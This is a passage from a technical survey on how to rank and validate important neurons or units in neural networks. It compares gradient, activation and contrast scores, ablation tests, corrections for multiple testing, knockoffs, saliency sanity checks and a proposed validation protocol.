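| Activation × gradient, margin between top two predictions | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone, top prediction | 6.31% |
| Activation × size of output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation | 2.72% |
| Standardised activation | 2.53% |

Every score that used a gradient did much better than every score that didn't. Multiplying the activation by the size of the neuron's output weights barely helped, so the strength of a neuron's output to the rest of the network was a poor substitute for its effect on the prediction in question. Activations were still useful, since the gradient alone covered about a third fewer prompts than the gradient multiplied by the activation.

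The test favours activation times gradient, which estimates the effect of setting a neuron to zero. Even the best score left about 90% of prompts unexplained. Shilov and colleagues attribute this partly to the limits of their search.

They also built a baseline by shuffling neurons between successful communities that activation times gradient had found, keeping each neuron in its own layer. This baseline covered 2.91% of prompts, slightly more than any activation score did. Truly random neurons would probably have done worse, so the result does not show that selecting neurons by activation is worse than selecting them at random.

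None of the three activation scores uses class labels. Standardising an activation shows how far a neuron is from its usual level, but does not compare one class of prompts with another. The activation modes that CODEC outperformed did not compare classes either. These results therefore count against ranking neurons by activity alone, but do not show how an association score that contrasts two classes would have done.

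### A contrast without a gradient

*Target-Oriented Pretraining Data Selection via Neuron-Activated Graph* (2026) provides some evidence on that question. Its method selects training text for a language model by finding text that activates the same neurons as examples of a target task. Each neuron's score, called impact, is the magnitude of its output within its layer and can be computed without a gradient.

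The researchers tested three ways of choosing 28 neurons in Qwen3-1.7B-Base, which has 28 layers. They chose the neurons with the highest mean impact, the neurons whose mean impact differed most between 10,000 examples from the target task and 10,000 random texts, or one random neuron per layer. The target task was HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the most plausible continuation of a short passage. They then set the chosen neurons to zero and measured accuracy on six tests, including TriviaQA, which consists of factual questions.

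| Neurons set to zero | HellaSwag | TriviaQA | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy) | 66.9% | 36.3% | 60.6% |
| Random (change in points) | 0.0 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Highest mean impact | +0.1 | −0.1 | −0.3 |
| Largest difference, target against random text | −14.0 | −34.3 | −17.8 |

(The results table gives the number of neurons as 25, while the description of the experiment says 28. Either is about 0.006% of the total.)

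Two lists computed from the same activations therefore had very different effects. The only difference was that one ranked neurons by their average activation and the other by a difference of means, the simplest association score.

The neurons selected by the contrast were not specific to the target, though. Accuracy on HellaSwag fell by less than the average, and accuracy on TriviaQA fell almost to zero. One possible reason is that a difference of raw means favours neurons with large activations, which tend to change the most when set to zero. Dividing the difference by each neuron's standard deviation would reduce this advantage, but the experiment did not include such a score.

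The results depend heavily on the test. Removing 20 neurons per layer, chosen for high impact on random inputs, lowered average accuracy by 23.5 points, compared with 0.2 for the same number of random neurons. High-impact neurons can therefore matter a great deal, even though the 28 with the highest mean did not.

In the other experiment, they ranked each layer's neurons by impact, split them into 122 bins of 50, and ablated one bin at a time in all layers. The correlation between a bin's mean impact and the change in the model's loss was 0.71, and removing the top bin changed the loss 159 times as much as removing neurons from the middle of the ranking. Across the whole ranking, impact was a good guide to the effect of ablation, although it was a poor way to choose the first 28 neurons.

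Comparing activations between classes may thus matter as much as using a gradient. Separating their effects would require testing four scores on the same model: activation alone, the difference in activation between classes, activation times gradient, and that difference times gradient. Shilov and colleagues tested the first and third, and the data-selection study tested the first two.

### Multiplying the contrast by the gradient

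The fourth score is a hybrid, because it combines an association with an attribution. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used hybrid scores to find the neurons that make a verb agree with its subject. They worked with pairs of inputs such as "The parents" and "The parent", for which the correct verbs are "are" and "is". If $g_i(x)$ is the gradient of the difference between the two verbs' logits, the simplest hybrid score over $N$ pairs is

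$$H_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,x')} \left(a_i(x) - a_i(x')\right) g_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is the original input and $x'$ the contrasting one. If the gradient is the same for every pair, the score is the difference of class means times the gradient, as in the relation for a linear readout.

Suppose one neuron has an activation of 4 on plural subjects and 1 on singular ones, and another has an activation of 10 on both. Both have a gradient of 0.5. With a baseline of zero, activation times gradient on a plural subject gives 2 for the first neuron and 5 for the second. The hybrid score is 1.5 for the first neuron and 0 for the second, because the second neuron's activation is the same for plural and singular subjects. A third neuron with a large difference in activation between plural and singular subjects but a gradient of zero would also get a hybrid score of 0.

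The researchers compared two versions of the score in Llama 3.1 8B. Their version of integrated gradients moves the neuron's activation, instead of the input, along the path. RelP, derived from relevance propagation, takes the gradient in a simplified copy of the network whose nonlinear steps behave linearly. In their setup, integrated gradients needed ten backward passes and RelP needed one.

For each ranking, they kept the top neurons and fixed the rest at their means, then did the reverse. Each time, they measured the remaining logit difference, rescaled so that the intact model scores 1 and a model with all the neurons ablated scores 0. They call this score faithfulness when the top neurons are kept and completeness when the top neurons are fixed. Completeness here is unrelated to the property of conductance with the same name. A good selection has faithfulness close to 1 and completeness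 close to 0.

RelP did better than integrated gradients in almost all settings, and came close to perfect on both measures with about 200 neurons. The model has about 459,000 MLP neurons, but the experiment counted the same neuron at two tokens as two neurons. The results are averages over four sentence patterns with 40 test pairs each, so they cover only a narrow skill.

With integrated gradients, ranking individual MLP neurons gave selections about 100 times smaller than ranking the coordinates of the MLP's output, each of which mixes the contributions of many neurons.

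Arora, Wu and colleagues found similar results when they replaced the contrasting input with a baseline of zero. This removed the contrast from the activations, but the output was still the difference between the logits of two verbs, so a neuron that supported both verbs equally would still score zero. A class contrast can therefore enter a score through the activations, the output or both.

### Rankings learned by masking

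Arora, Acharya and colleagues (2026), in *Matryoshka Attribution*, train a ranking instead of computing it from a formula. Each component starts with a score of zero, and the training repeats four steps:

1. Choose a random number $k$ of components to keep.
2. Convert the scores into mask values between 0 and 1 that add up to $k$, with higher values for higher scores.
3. Blend each component's activation with its value on a contrasting input, using more of the contrasting value when the mask value is low.
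4. Adjust the scores by gradient descent so that the model keeps its original answer.

Because $k$ changes from step to step, training produces a single ranking that should work at every mask size. The researchers prove that the first gradient in training equals the activation difference times the gradient, computed in the partly masked model. Learned masks therefore begin as a hybrid score. Later steps adjust each component's score while others are partly masked, so they can partly account for redundancy.

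They tested the method on a public benchmark with 12 combinations of model and task. Its average score for ranking connections between components was 5.6, compared with 1.95 for the next-best entry. The score is the area under the curve of faithfulness plotted against the share of components kept, from 0.1% to 100%. A selection that preserved the intact model's logit difference exactly at every size would score about 1.

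A score of 5.6, compared with about 0.25 for a random order, therefore means that the masked models often favoured the correct answer much more strongly than the intact models did. This is likely because masking the evidence for other classes raised the target, as it did in the sufficiency test for dogs. The researchers acknowledge that faithfulness can far exceed 1 and that the score depends mostly on large selections. They report that their method also does well on a second measure they added, which counts how often the masked model prefers the correct answer and gives more weight to small selections.

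They also computed rank correlations between the learned rankings and those from other methods. Most of the disagreement came from MLP blocks rather than attention heads.

### Gradients and ablation in small transformers

In *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats*, Ye (2026) found that the same gradient score can track ablation well on one task and poorly on another. Ye trained small transformers to reverse or sort lists of three to seven numbers, then tested them on lists of eight to eleven. Each network had 20 components to rank: 16 attention heads and four MLP blocks.

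The gradient score was the average size of the gradient of the loss with respect to a component's weights. Unlike the attribution scores for units, it measures sensitivity to a change in the weights and does not include the component's activation. Ye compared this score with the drop in accuracy after fixing the component's output at its mean.

The average rank correlation was 0.72 for nine networks that reversed lists and 0.27 for ten that sorted them. Correlations for individual sorting networks ranged from −0.18 to 0.64. When components were fixed at zero instead, the averages were 0.73 and 0.34, so the choice of replacement value does not explain the difference between the tasks.

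In the sorting networks, the gradient score tended to rank heads in the second of the four layers higher than ablation did, and heads in the last layer lower. Ye calls components "gradient bloats" if the gradient score ranks them at least six places higher than ablation does, and "hidden heroes" if it ranks them at least six places lower. Despite these names, the gradient score is not necessarily wrong where the two rankings differ, because the sorting networks contained redundant components, and ablating these one at a time understates their importance. Removing one bloat lowered accuracy by 3.1 points on average, while removing all of them together lowered it by 43.8 points.

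Ye describes the joint loss as 14 times what the individual results predict, but that figure compares the loss from a whole group with the average loss from one member. The ten networks had 35 such heads, or about 3.5 each, so the individual losses add up to roughly 11 points. The joint loss is about four times that sum, which is still strong evidence of redundancy.

Ye also removed the two most extreme components of each kind.

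| Task | Accuracy lost without the bloats | Accuracy lost without the heroes |
|---|---|---|
| Reversing | 10.1 points | 36.4 points |
| Sorting | 25.4 points | 13.9 points |

The components that the gradient supposedly overrated on sorting mattered more as a pair. The losses varied widely between networks, but they suggest that the gradient ranking was partly right where single ablation was misleading. The large effect of removing the heroes is also less surprising because Ye selected them for ranking higher by ablation than by gradient.

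Shilov and colleagues' vowel experiment shows that even two ablation rankings can disagree. They found a community of six neurons that promotes words beginning with a vowel after "an". They removed all the other MLP neurons except the "always on" ones from the six layers containing these neurons, then tested every subset of the six. The average KL divergence from the original prediction was 0.06 with all six neurons and 4.56 with none.

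When the six neurons are ranked by the effect of keeping each one alone, a neuron in layer 14 comes first. Keeping only that neuron lowered the divergence from 4.56 to 0.68. But removing any one of the six from the full set barely changed the prediction, so they are almost tied when ranked by single ablation. Other communities have less redundancy. In one that copies a name from earlier in the text, removing a single neuron raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

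### Agreement between methods

Because redundancy makes it hard to say which ranking is correct, some researchers measure how much the methods agree. Fan, Dalvi and colleagues (2023) proposed this in *Evaluating Neuron Interpretation Methods of NLP Models*, reasoning that we can have more confidence in a method that agrees with the majority. One of their measures is the average overlap between a method's top neurons and those of the other methods. Another counts each method's list as a set of votes and gives a method a higher score if many other methods also chose its neurons.

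The weakness of this approach is that methods may agree because they work in similar ways. For example, *NeurFlow* (Cao, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of selecting important units for ten random classes in two image classifiers, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. Its own method uses integrated gradients to work backwards from a class output, selecting the units in each layer that most affect those already selected in the next. NeuronMCT, by Khakzar and colleagues, is a contribution-based method. NeuCEPT uses knockoffs, a statistical technique that tests whether a variable is related to an outcome after accounting for the other variables.

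All three selected the same number of units, so the overlap in the table is the share of units that two lists have in common.

| Methods compared | ResNet50 | GoogLeNet |
|---|---|---|
| NeurFlow and NeuronMCT | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| NeuronMCT and NeuCEPT | 0.48 | 0.55 |
| NeurFlow and NeuCEPT | 0.49 | 0.56 |

A majority vote would favor the two contribution-based methods over the statistical one, regardless of which found the more important units. Adding more gradient methods would increase the majority without adding independent evidence.

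Cao and colleagues also compared scores with the effects of ablation. For a chosen unit, they recorded the 50 image patches that activated it most, removed random groups of units from the previous layer, and counted how many of the 50 patches remained in the top 50. They then correlated the change in the top 50 with the sum of the removed units' scores. Integrated gradients gave higher correlations than the plain gradient, relevance propagation and two other gradient methods, and about the same correlations as a third other gradient method. The knockoff score did poorly. When they removed single units, the correlation for integrated gradients was above 0.6 in every layer, but it fell as they removed larger groups.

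This test measures the effect on another hidden unit rather than on a class. In a separate test of the effect on predictions, Cao and colleagues found that for 50 random classes, masking the units chosen by NeurFlow lowered accuracy more than masking the same number of random units. They compared this effect with that of masking NeuCEPT's units for only three classes. On images of a bald eagle and a great white shark, masking groups chosen with NeuCEPT did not change the predicted probabilities, while masking smaller groups chosen with NeurFlow changed them substantially. For bees, both methods found groups that changed the prediction.

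They also compared integrated gradients with a ranking by the size of the weights between two layers. Removing the top 16 units by integrated gradients left a smaller share of the original patches in the top 50 than removing the top 16 by weight size. The difference was only 8.2 percentage points in ResNet50 and 1.3 in GoogLeNet, where the weights alone worked almost as well.

Methods that differ more in design can also agree. In *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), Feucht and colleagues identified neurons by learning which directions in activation space carry the answer to a sum. Shilov and colleagues compared these neurons with the ones ranked highest by activation times gradient. In a layer of 14,336 neurons, the top 40 by activation times gradient included 17 of the 28 that Feucht and colleagues had identified for ordinary addition and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays. Both methods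 are meant to find neurons that affect the output, but they do so in different ways, so their agreement is stronger evidence than agreement between two gradient scores.

Low agreement is equally hard to interpret. Kadir and colleagues used two ablation-based searches to find the attention heads that retrieve network information. One tested heads individually, while the other built up a set by repeatedly adding the head whose removal did the most further damage. The two sets shared only three to five heads out of 20, yet removing either set did about the same damage.

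## Checks against chance and known answers

A search through thousands of units always produces a top-ranked unit for every class, even if no unit is related to that class. To identify real associations, researchers compare the scores with those expected by chance, or test the method on a network where they already know which units are relevant.

### Two million scores

Suppose a layer has 2,000 units and the network sorts images into 1,000 classes, so the association matrix has two million entries. A significance test at the 5% level passes one in 20 entries that have no real association, so about 100,000 entries would pass even if no unit were related to any class.

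*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. Because the standard analysis of the time made many comparisons without correcting for them, it found spots in the salmon's brain that seemed to respond to emotional scenes. The paper reports a similar result for the language model BERT with random weights. On 300 sentences from film reviews, some combinations of the model's activations were correlated, at the 5% significance level, with whether the sentence was positive.

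The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With two million tests, an entry passes only if its p-value is below 0.000000025. This limits the family-wise error rate, the probability of at least one false pass in the matrix, to 5%. Many real but weak associations also fail this stricter test.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure instead limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of passes that are false. It finds the largest $k$ for which the $k$th smallest p-value is at most $0.05k/2{,}000{,}000$, then passes the entries with the $k$ smallest p-values. If 10,000 entries pass, the cut-off is 0.00025 and we should expect no more than about 500 of them to be false. The usual proof assumes that the tests are independent or positively related, which may not hold for scores from one network.

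Neither correction measures how strong an association is. With 50,000 images, a correlation of about 0.025 passes even the Bonferroni threshold, but a unit with a correlation that weak would be useless as a detector.

### Shuffled labels, untrained networks and held-out images

Shuffling the labels gives a threshold without any formula for p-values. To test the dog row, we keep the activations fixed, shuffle the labels among the images, recompute all 2,000 scores and record the highest. After 1,000 shuffles, a unit passes if its real score beats at least 950 of these maxima. This method automatically accounts for correlated units, small classes and nearly silent neurons. Applied to the audio model described earlier, it would show how many "class-specific" neurons to expect for each country by chance alone.

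Shuffling cannot show that training created the association. A channel with random weights might respond to blue, which is more common in photographs of ships than of dogs. Its correlation with "ship" would be real, so it would pass a shuffle test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* therefore recommends running the same analysis on a network with the same design and random weights. For probes, this comparison removed some false discoveries and made the remaining effects much smaller. Randomising a single block can also help show where an association appears, and using a checkpoint from partway through training can help show when.

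Even a unit that passes probably has an inflated score, because we chose it for having the highest one. Suppose 2,000 independent units have no relation to dogs, and we measure each unit's correlation with the dog label on 400 images. Each correlation has a standard error of about 0.05, and the highest of the 2,000 will be around 0.17. On 400 new images, the same unit's correlation will be zero on average. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore advise testing a unit's label on different data from those used to find it.

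One of the two label tests mentioned earlier deletes half of a concept's labels at random, which should lower the score of a unit that matches the concept. The difference of class means fails this test. Suppose dogs make up one image in 1,000 and a unit's mean activation is 4 on dogs and 1 on everything else. If we delete half the dog labels, the mean on labelled dogs stays at 4 and the mean on the rest rises to 1.0015, so the difference falls only from 3 to 2.9985. The correlation falls by almost a third. A high difference of means is therefore weak evidence that the label has the right scope.

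### Testing groups of units from the top down

Testing units one at a time has another weakness, which is that a unit can pass merely because it is correlated with a unit that carries the information. *Localizing Predictive Concepts Encoded in Neural Representations via Hierarchical Testing* (2026), from October 2026, introduces a procedure called CUTTIE that tests what a group of units adds to the rest of its layer. If $S_C$ is the group's scores, $S_{\bar C}$ the scores of all the other units and $Y$ the differences between the class responses, the hypothesis to reject is

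$$Y \perp\!\!\!\perp S_C \mid S_{\bar C}$$

In words, once we know the scores of the other units, the group provides no further information about the classes. The procedure works as follows:

1. Record each unit's scores, which are either activations or relevance scores. The relevance scores come from a version of relevance propagation that gives each unit one score per class.
2. On one sample, arrange the units in a tree that joins strongly correlated units first. The whole layer is the root and single units are the leaves.
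3. On a separate sample, test the root. If it passes, test its two branches, and continue down each branch until a group fails.
4. Use a stricter threshold for smaller groups. A group of $|C|$ units in a layer of $M$ has to reach a p-value of $0.05\,|C|/M$.

In a layer of 100 units, the threshold is 0.01 for a group of 20 and 0.0005 for a single unit. The test uses the other units to predict both the class responses and the group's scores, then checks whether the two sets of prediction errors are correlated.

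The tree helps when two units carry the same information. Each unit fails the test individually because it adds nothing to the other, but the pair can pass when tested together. A second tree, built over the classes, shows which classes a group of units distinguishes.

The procedure keeps the family-wise error rate over all these groups at or below 5% if the tree comes from separate data and the p-values are valid. Valid p-values are harder to guarantee, because they require the predictions from the other units to be accurate enough.

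The researchers first tried the method on an artificial network where they knew the answer. They inserted short DNA patterns into random sequences and built 32 units that each detected one pattern. Half of the patterns affected the four class responses, and the network used half of the units.

| Units | Pattern affects the responses | Network uses the unit | Activation test | Relevance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
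| 1–8 | yes | yes | detects | detects |
| 9–16 | yes | no | detects | does not detect |
| 17–24 (shortcuts) | no | yes | does not detect | does not detect |
| 25–32 | no | no | does not detect | does not detect |

Over 200 repetitions, the family-wise error rate stayed close to 5%, and with 2,000 or more sequences the method found nearly all the units it should have. A ranking by mean absolute score included a wrong unit almost every time. Only about half of its selections were right at any sample size, even though the researchers supplied the number of units to select.

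They then made some of the shortcuts correlate with real units. Testing units one at a time with a Bonferroni correction now produced a false pass in nearly every repetition, so correcting for the number of tests does not solve the problem of correlated units. CUTTIE's error rate stayed near 5%. With relevance scores, it also passed four shortcuts that were correlated with informative but unused units. These passes were correct under the hypothesis, because the unused units have no relevance and only the shortcuts still carried their information. But this means that a unit can pass even if its own pattern has no effect on the responses.

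The researchers also applied the relevance version to a network that predicts how accessible stretches of zebrafish DNA are in 12 cell types. The method selected 112 of the 352 units in five layers. Many first-layer units matched known DNA patterns from the right cell types, such as the pattern bound by the protein GATA2 for endoderm, although the network was never given these patterns. The test sequences were not fully held out, because they came from chromosomes that the researchers had used to choose the final version of the network. Nobody has reported results for the method on an image classifier.

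### Knockoffs and the goldfish neuron

*NeuCEPT* (Vu, Nguyen and Thai, 2022) controls the false discovery rate with knockoffs, which are fake copies of the units. A unit's knockoff has the same statistical relations to the other units as the original, but its values are generated without using the class output. Each unit and its knockoff get an importance score, and $W_j$ is the unit's score minus the knockoff's. If a unit carries no information about the class output beyond what the other units carry, it and its knockoff are equally likely to score higher, so $W_j$ is as likely to be negative as positive.

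The number of large negative differences therefore gives an estimate of how many large positive ones are accidents. To keep the false discovery rate below $q$, we select every unit with $W_j \geq t$, where $t$ is the smallest threshold for which

$$\frac{1 + \#\{j : W_j \leq -t\}}{\#\{j : W_j \geq t\}} \leq q$$

Suppose 20 units have a difference of at least 2 and one has a difference of −2 or less. The ratio is (1 + 1)/20 = 0.1, so we can select the 20 units with $q = 0.1$. Vu and colleagues express this as a precision of at least 90%. The guarantee holds on average over repetitions, so a particular list may have lower precision.

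A selection is "correct" if the unit belongs to the Markov blanket of the class output, the smallest set of units in the layer that, once known, leaves the others with no further information about the output. The guarantee assumes that there is only one such set, which exact duplicates violate. It also assumes that we know the joint distribution of the activations, which in practice we have to estimate. Vu and colleagues rely on earlier tests by the method's inventors, in which rough estimates rarely pushed the error rate above its limit.

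They set the precision between 0.9 and 0.98 for a small digit network, between 0.4 and 0.8 for a VGG network, and at 0.6 for the image classifier Inception-v3. At 0.6, up to 40% of the selected units could be false on average. They also combined 50 runs to get more stable results, but a guarantee for one run does not automatically apply to the combination.

In Inception-v3, the method selected neuron 322 in one of the middle layers for the class "goldfish", although that neuron is not among the most active for the class. It is active on only one of two groups of goldfish images, one mostly showing a single fish and the other a shoal. Neuron 305 similarly separates close-ups of a bee from pictures dominated by flowers. Averaging activity over all images of a class would hide both neurons.

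The method uses only images of the chosen class, so it finds units that account for variation in the output within that class, not units that separate the class from others. The goldfish neuron may be important for telling shoals from single fish but do little to separate goldfish from sharks. Vu and colleagues ran ablation tests only on the digit and VGG networks, so the effect of neuron 322 on goldfish accuracy is still unknown.

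The NeuCEPT paper tests its method against a known answer. It trains one network to recognise the ten digits, then retrains it to classify them only as odd or even. It trains a second network on odd and even from the start. The first network should distinguish among the five even digits more than the second. The neurons that NeuCEPT selected showed this difference consistently, while in some layers the neurons chosen by gradient methods did not. The experiment assumes that the retrained network still uses its knowledge of the separate digits, but it might have kept that knowledge without using it.

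### Randomising weights and labels

A gradient score should depend on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests of this for pixel maps. One replaces the trained weights with random values, layer by layer from the output down, and compares the new maps with the originals. The other trains a new network on shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with the originals. If a map barely changes in either test, it cannot explain what the network learned from the data.

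The maps from plain gradients changed with the network's weights, as did those from GradCAM, which scales a layer's channels by their gradients to make a coarse heat map. Guided backpropagation, which drops negative gradients on the way back through each ReLU, produced almost the same maps whatever the weights were. These maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which doesn't use a network.

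Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave mixed results. After Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network, a bird was still recognisable in the maps, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. When the ranking included signs, its correlation with the original ranking fell to zero almost at once. The researchers found that the input dominates its product with the gradient.

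The same can happen with activation times gradient in a hidden layer. Suppose three units have activations of 10, 5 and 1 and gradients of 0.5, −0.8 and 0.3, so their scores are 5, −4 and 0.3. If we randomise the later layers and the gradients become −0.6, 0.7 and −0.4, the scores become −6, 3.5 and −0.4. This reverses the units' order by signed value but leaves their order by absolute value unchanged. A ranking that ignores signs may therefore measure little more than how active each unit is.

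For units, it is best to randomise only the layers after them. Their activations then stay the same, so any change in the attribution ranking comes from the layers between the units and the output. The shuffled-label test is harder to adapt because it requires training a new network, and unit 40 in one network has no counterpart in another. This leaves only overall properties to compare, such as how high the top scores are.

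*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) weakened the earlier conclusions about particular methods by showing that the result of the weight test depends on the images. It used pictures built to contain several objects, only one of which determined the label. Plain gradients and guided backpropagation both passed the test on these pictures, so it gave no reason to prefer either method.

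The result can also depend on how similarity is measured. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomised the last three layers of VGG16 and compared the maps from SplitLRP, a variant of relevance propagation, with the originals. The rank correlation was about 1.00, which suggests that SplitLRP fails the test, but the structural similarity was only about 0.5. The paper uses the test as one diagnostic among several. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) likewise calls such checks necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be useless for a particular purpose.

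*AttributionLab* (2023) describes a simpler check based on changing the class. For a photograph of a dog and a cat, the map for the dog logit should differ from the map for the cat logit. The rankings of units for the two logits should also differ.

### Heat maps in the right place

Another way to test an attribution is to compare it with regions that people have marked. *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity* (Moayeri, Pope and colleagues, 2022) introduced a dataset for this, RIVAL10. It contains about 26,000 photographs in ten classes, with outlines of the object and of 18 attributes such as wheels, wings and floppy ears.

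They used it to find units for attributes in the last hidden layer of a ResNet50. For each unit, they took the ten training images of a class that activated it most, made a GradCAM heat map of the regions that activated the unit, and kept the area above half of the map's maximum. They measured the overlap between this area and the outlined attribute as intersection over union, which is the shared area divided by the total area the two regions cover. If the kept area covers 100 pixels, the ears cover 80, and 60 pixels are in both, the overlap is 60/120 = 0.5.

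For each attribute, they selected the unit with the highest average overlap. Because a search through a whole layer can find a match by chance, they checked the selected unit on test images not used in the search. For floppy ears on dogs, the overlap was above 0.5 on average, so the match was not an accident of the ten images used to select the unit. Some of the test images may have been in the network's original training data. A comparison with random units would show how much overlap any unit active on dogs' heads would have.

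This is good evidence that the unit responds to floppy ears, but it does not show that the unit affects the dog logit. The map traces the unit's activation back to the pixels without involving the later layers, so a unit that correlates with dogs can have a perfect map even if the dog logit doesn't use it.

Even a map that starts from the class output can mislead. In one run with the artificial DNA network, ranking by relevance selected eight units, five of which were shortcuts. The maps of these five were as clean as those of the real units, because each shortcut unit detected its pattern.

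Moayeri and colleagues found a related problem with using heat maps to compare whole networks. They added noise to either the object or the background and recorded how much accuracy fell. This test showed that networks differed widely in how much they relied on the background. But the networks scored about the same on how well their heat maps overlapped with the object, so the maps did not reveal this difference.

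### Testing a label on new images

Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, generate new images to test what a neuron responds to. Their method, SIEVE, has three steps:

1. Select neurons with a clear preference, meaning that the 99th percentile of their activations is more than ten times the median. Take each neuron's 20 most activating images.
2. Crop the active region of each image, sort the crops into clusters, and use CLIP, a model that matches images with text, to choose two descriptions per cluster.
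3. Generate images from each description and count how many activate the neuron more than 99% of ordinary images do. This share is the activation rate.

For neuron 162 in a ResNet-18, the first two steps produced the labels "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate was 26% for the beards and 98% for the coat, so only the second label remained.

In ResNet-50, the average activation rate of SIEVE's labels was 86%, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. However, SIEVE discards labels with below-average rates before computing this average, which necessarily raises it. With those labels included, the average was 73%, which is a fairer comparison, though SIEVE had still excluded neurons without a clear preference.

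The activation threshold is much stricter than the "above zero" rule in the concept-induction studies, and only 1% of ordinary images exceed it. Passing the test still does not rule out a broader label, because a neuron for fur of any kind would pass the test for curly coats. One should therefore also generate images of close alternatives, such as straight coats. The test also depends on the image generator. On a network trained on satellite photographs, which the generator imitates poorly, the average rate was 75%.

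Ji and colleagues call this an intervention, but they change the input rather than the neuron, so it tests only the neuron's response. They use ablation to test the neuron's effect on the output. Neuron 39 in ResNet-50 responds to cats' eyes, and removing it mainly lowered accuracy on cats and related animals. They report both tests together for only a few examples.

### A validation protocol

The checks can be combined to test a ranking of units for one class, in this order:

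1. **Rank on one set of images and test on another.** Choose the layer, the score and the number of units $k$ before looking at the test images. If $k$ needs tuning, use a third set.
2. **Compare with matched random units.** Draw 99 random sets of $k$ units from the same layer, replacing each ranked unit with one of similar mean activation. Without this matching, a ranking can win merely by selecting very active units.
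3. **Use several mask values.** Fix the units at zero, at their means, and at their activations on random images of other classes. An effect that appears only at zero may come from constant supports.
4. **Measure target and off-target accuracy.** Report similar classes, such as wolves, separately, and include the false positive rate.
5. **Repeat with different seeds.** Use new divisions of the images and, if possible, networks trained from different random starts. Repeat the whole search in each network and compare the sizes of the effects.

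Suppose masking the top 20 dog units lowers accuracy on dogs by 30 points, and none of the 99 matched sets lowers it by more than 12. If the ranking were no better than a matched random choice, its top 20 units would cause the largest drop of the 100 sets only 1% of the time. If we test many classes this way, we again have to correct for the number of tests, and 99 random sets will be too few.

A ranking can pass every step without being the only good answer. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes networks as overdetermined when several separate mechanisms are each enough to produce the same behaviour. To look for this, we can exclude the top 20 units, select the next 20 and mask only those. If masking them does as much damage as masking the first 20, either set may be needed for dogs, and calling just one of them "the dog units" would be arbitrary.
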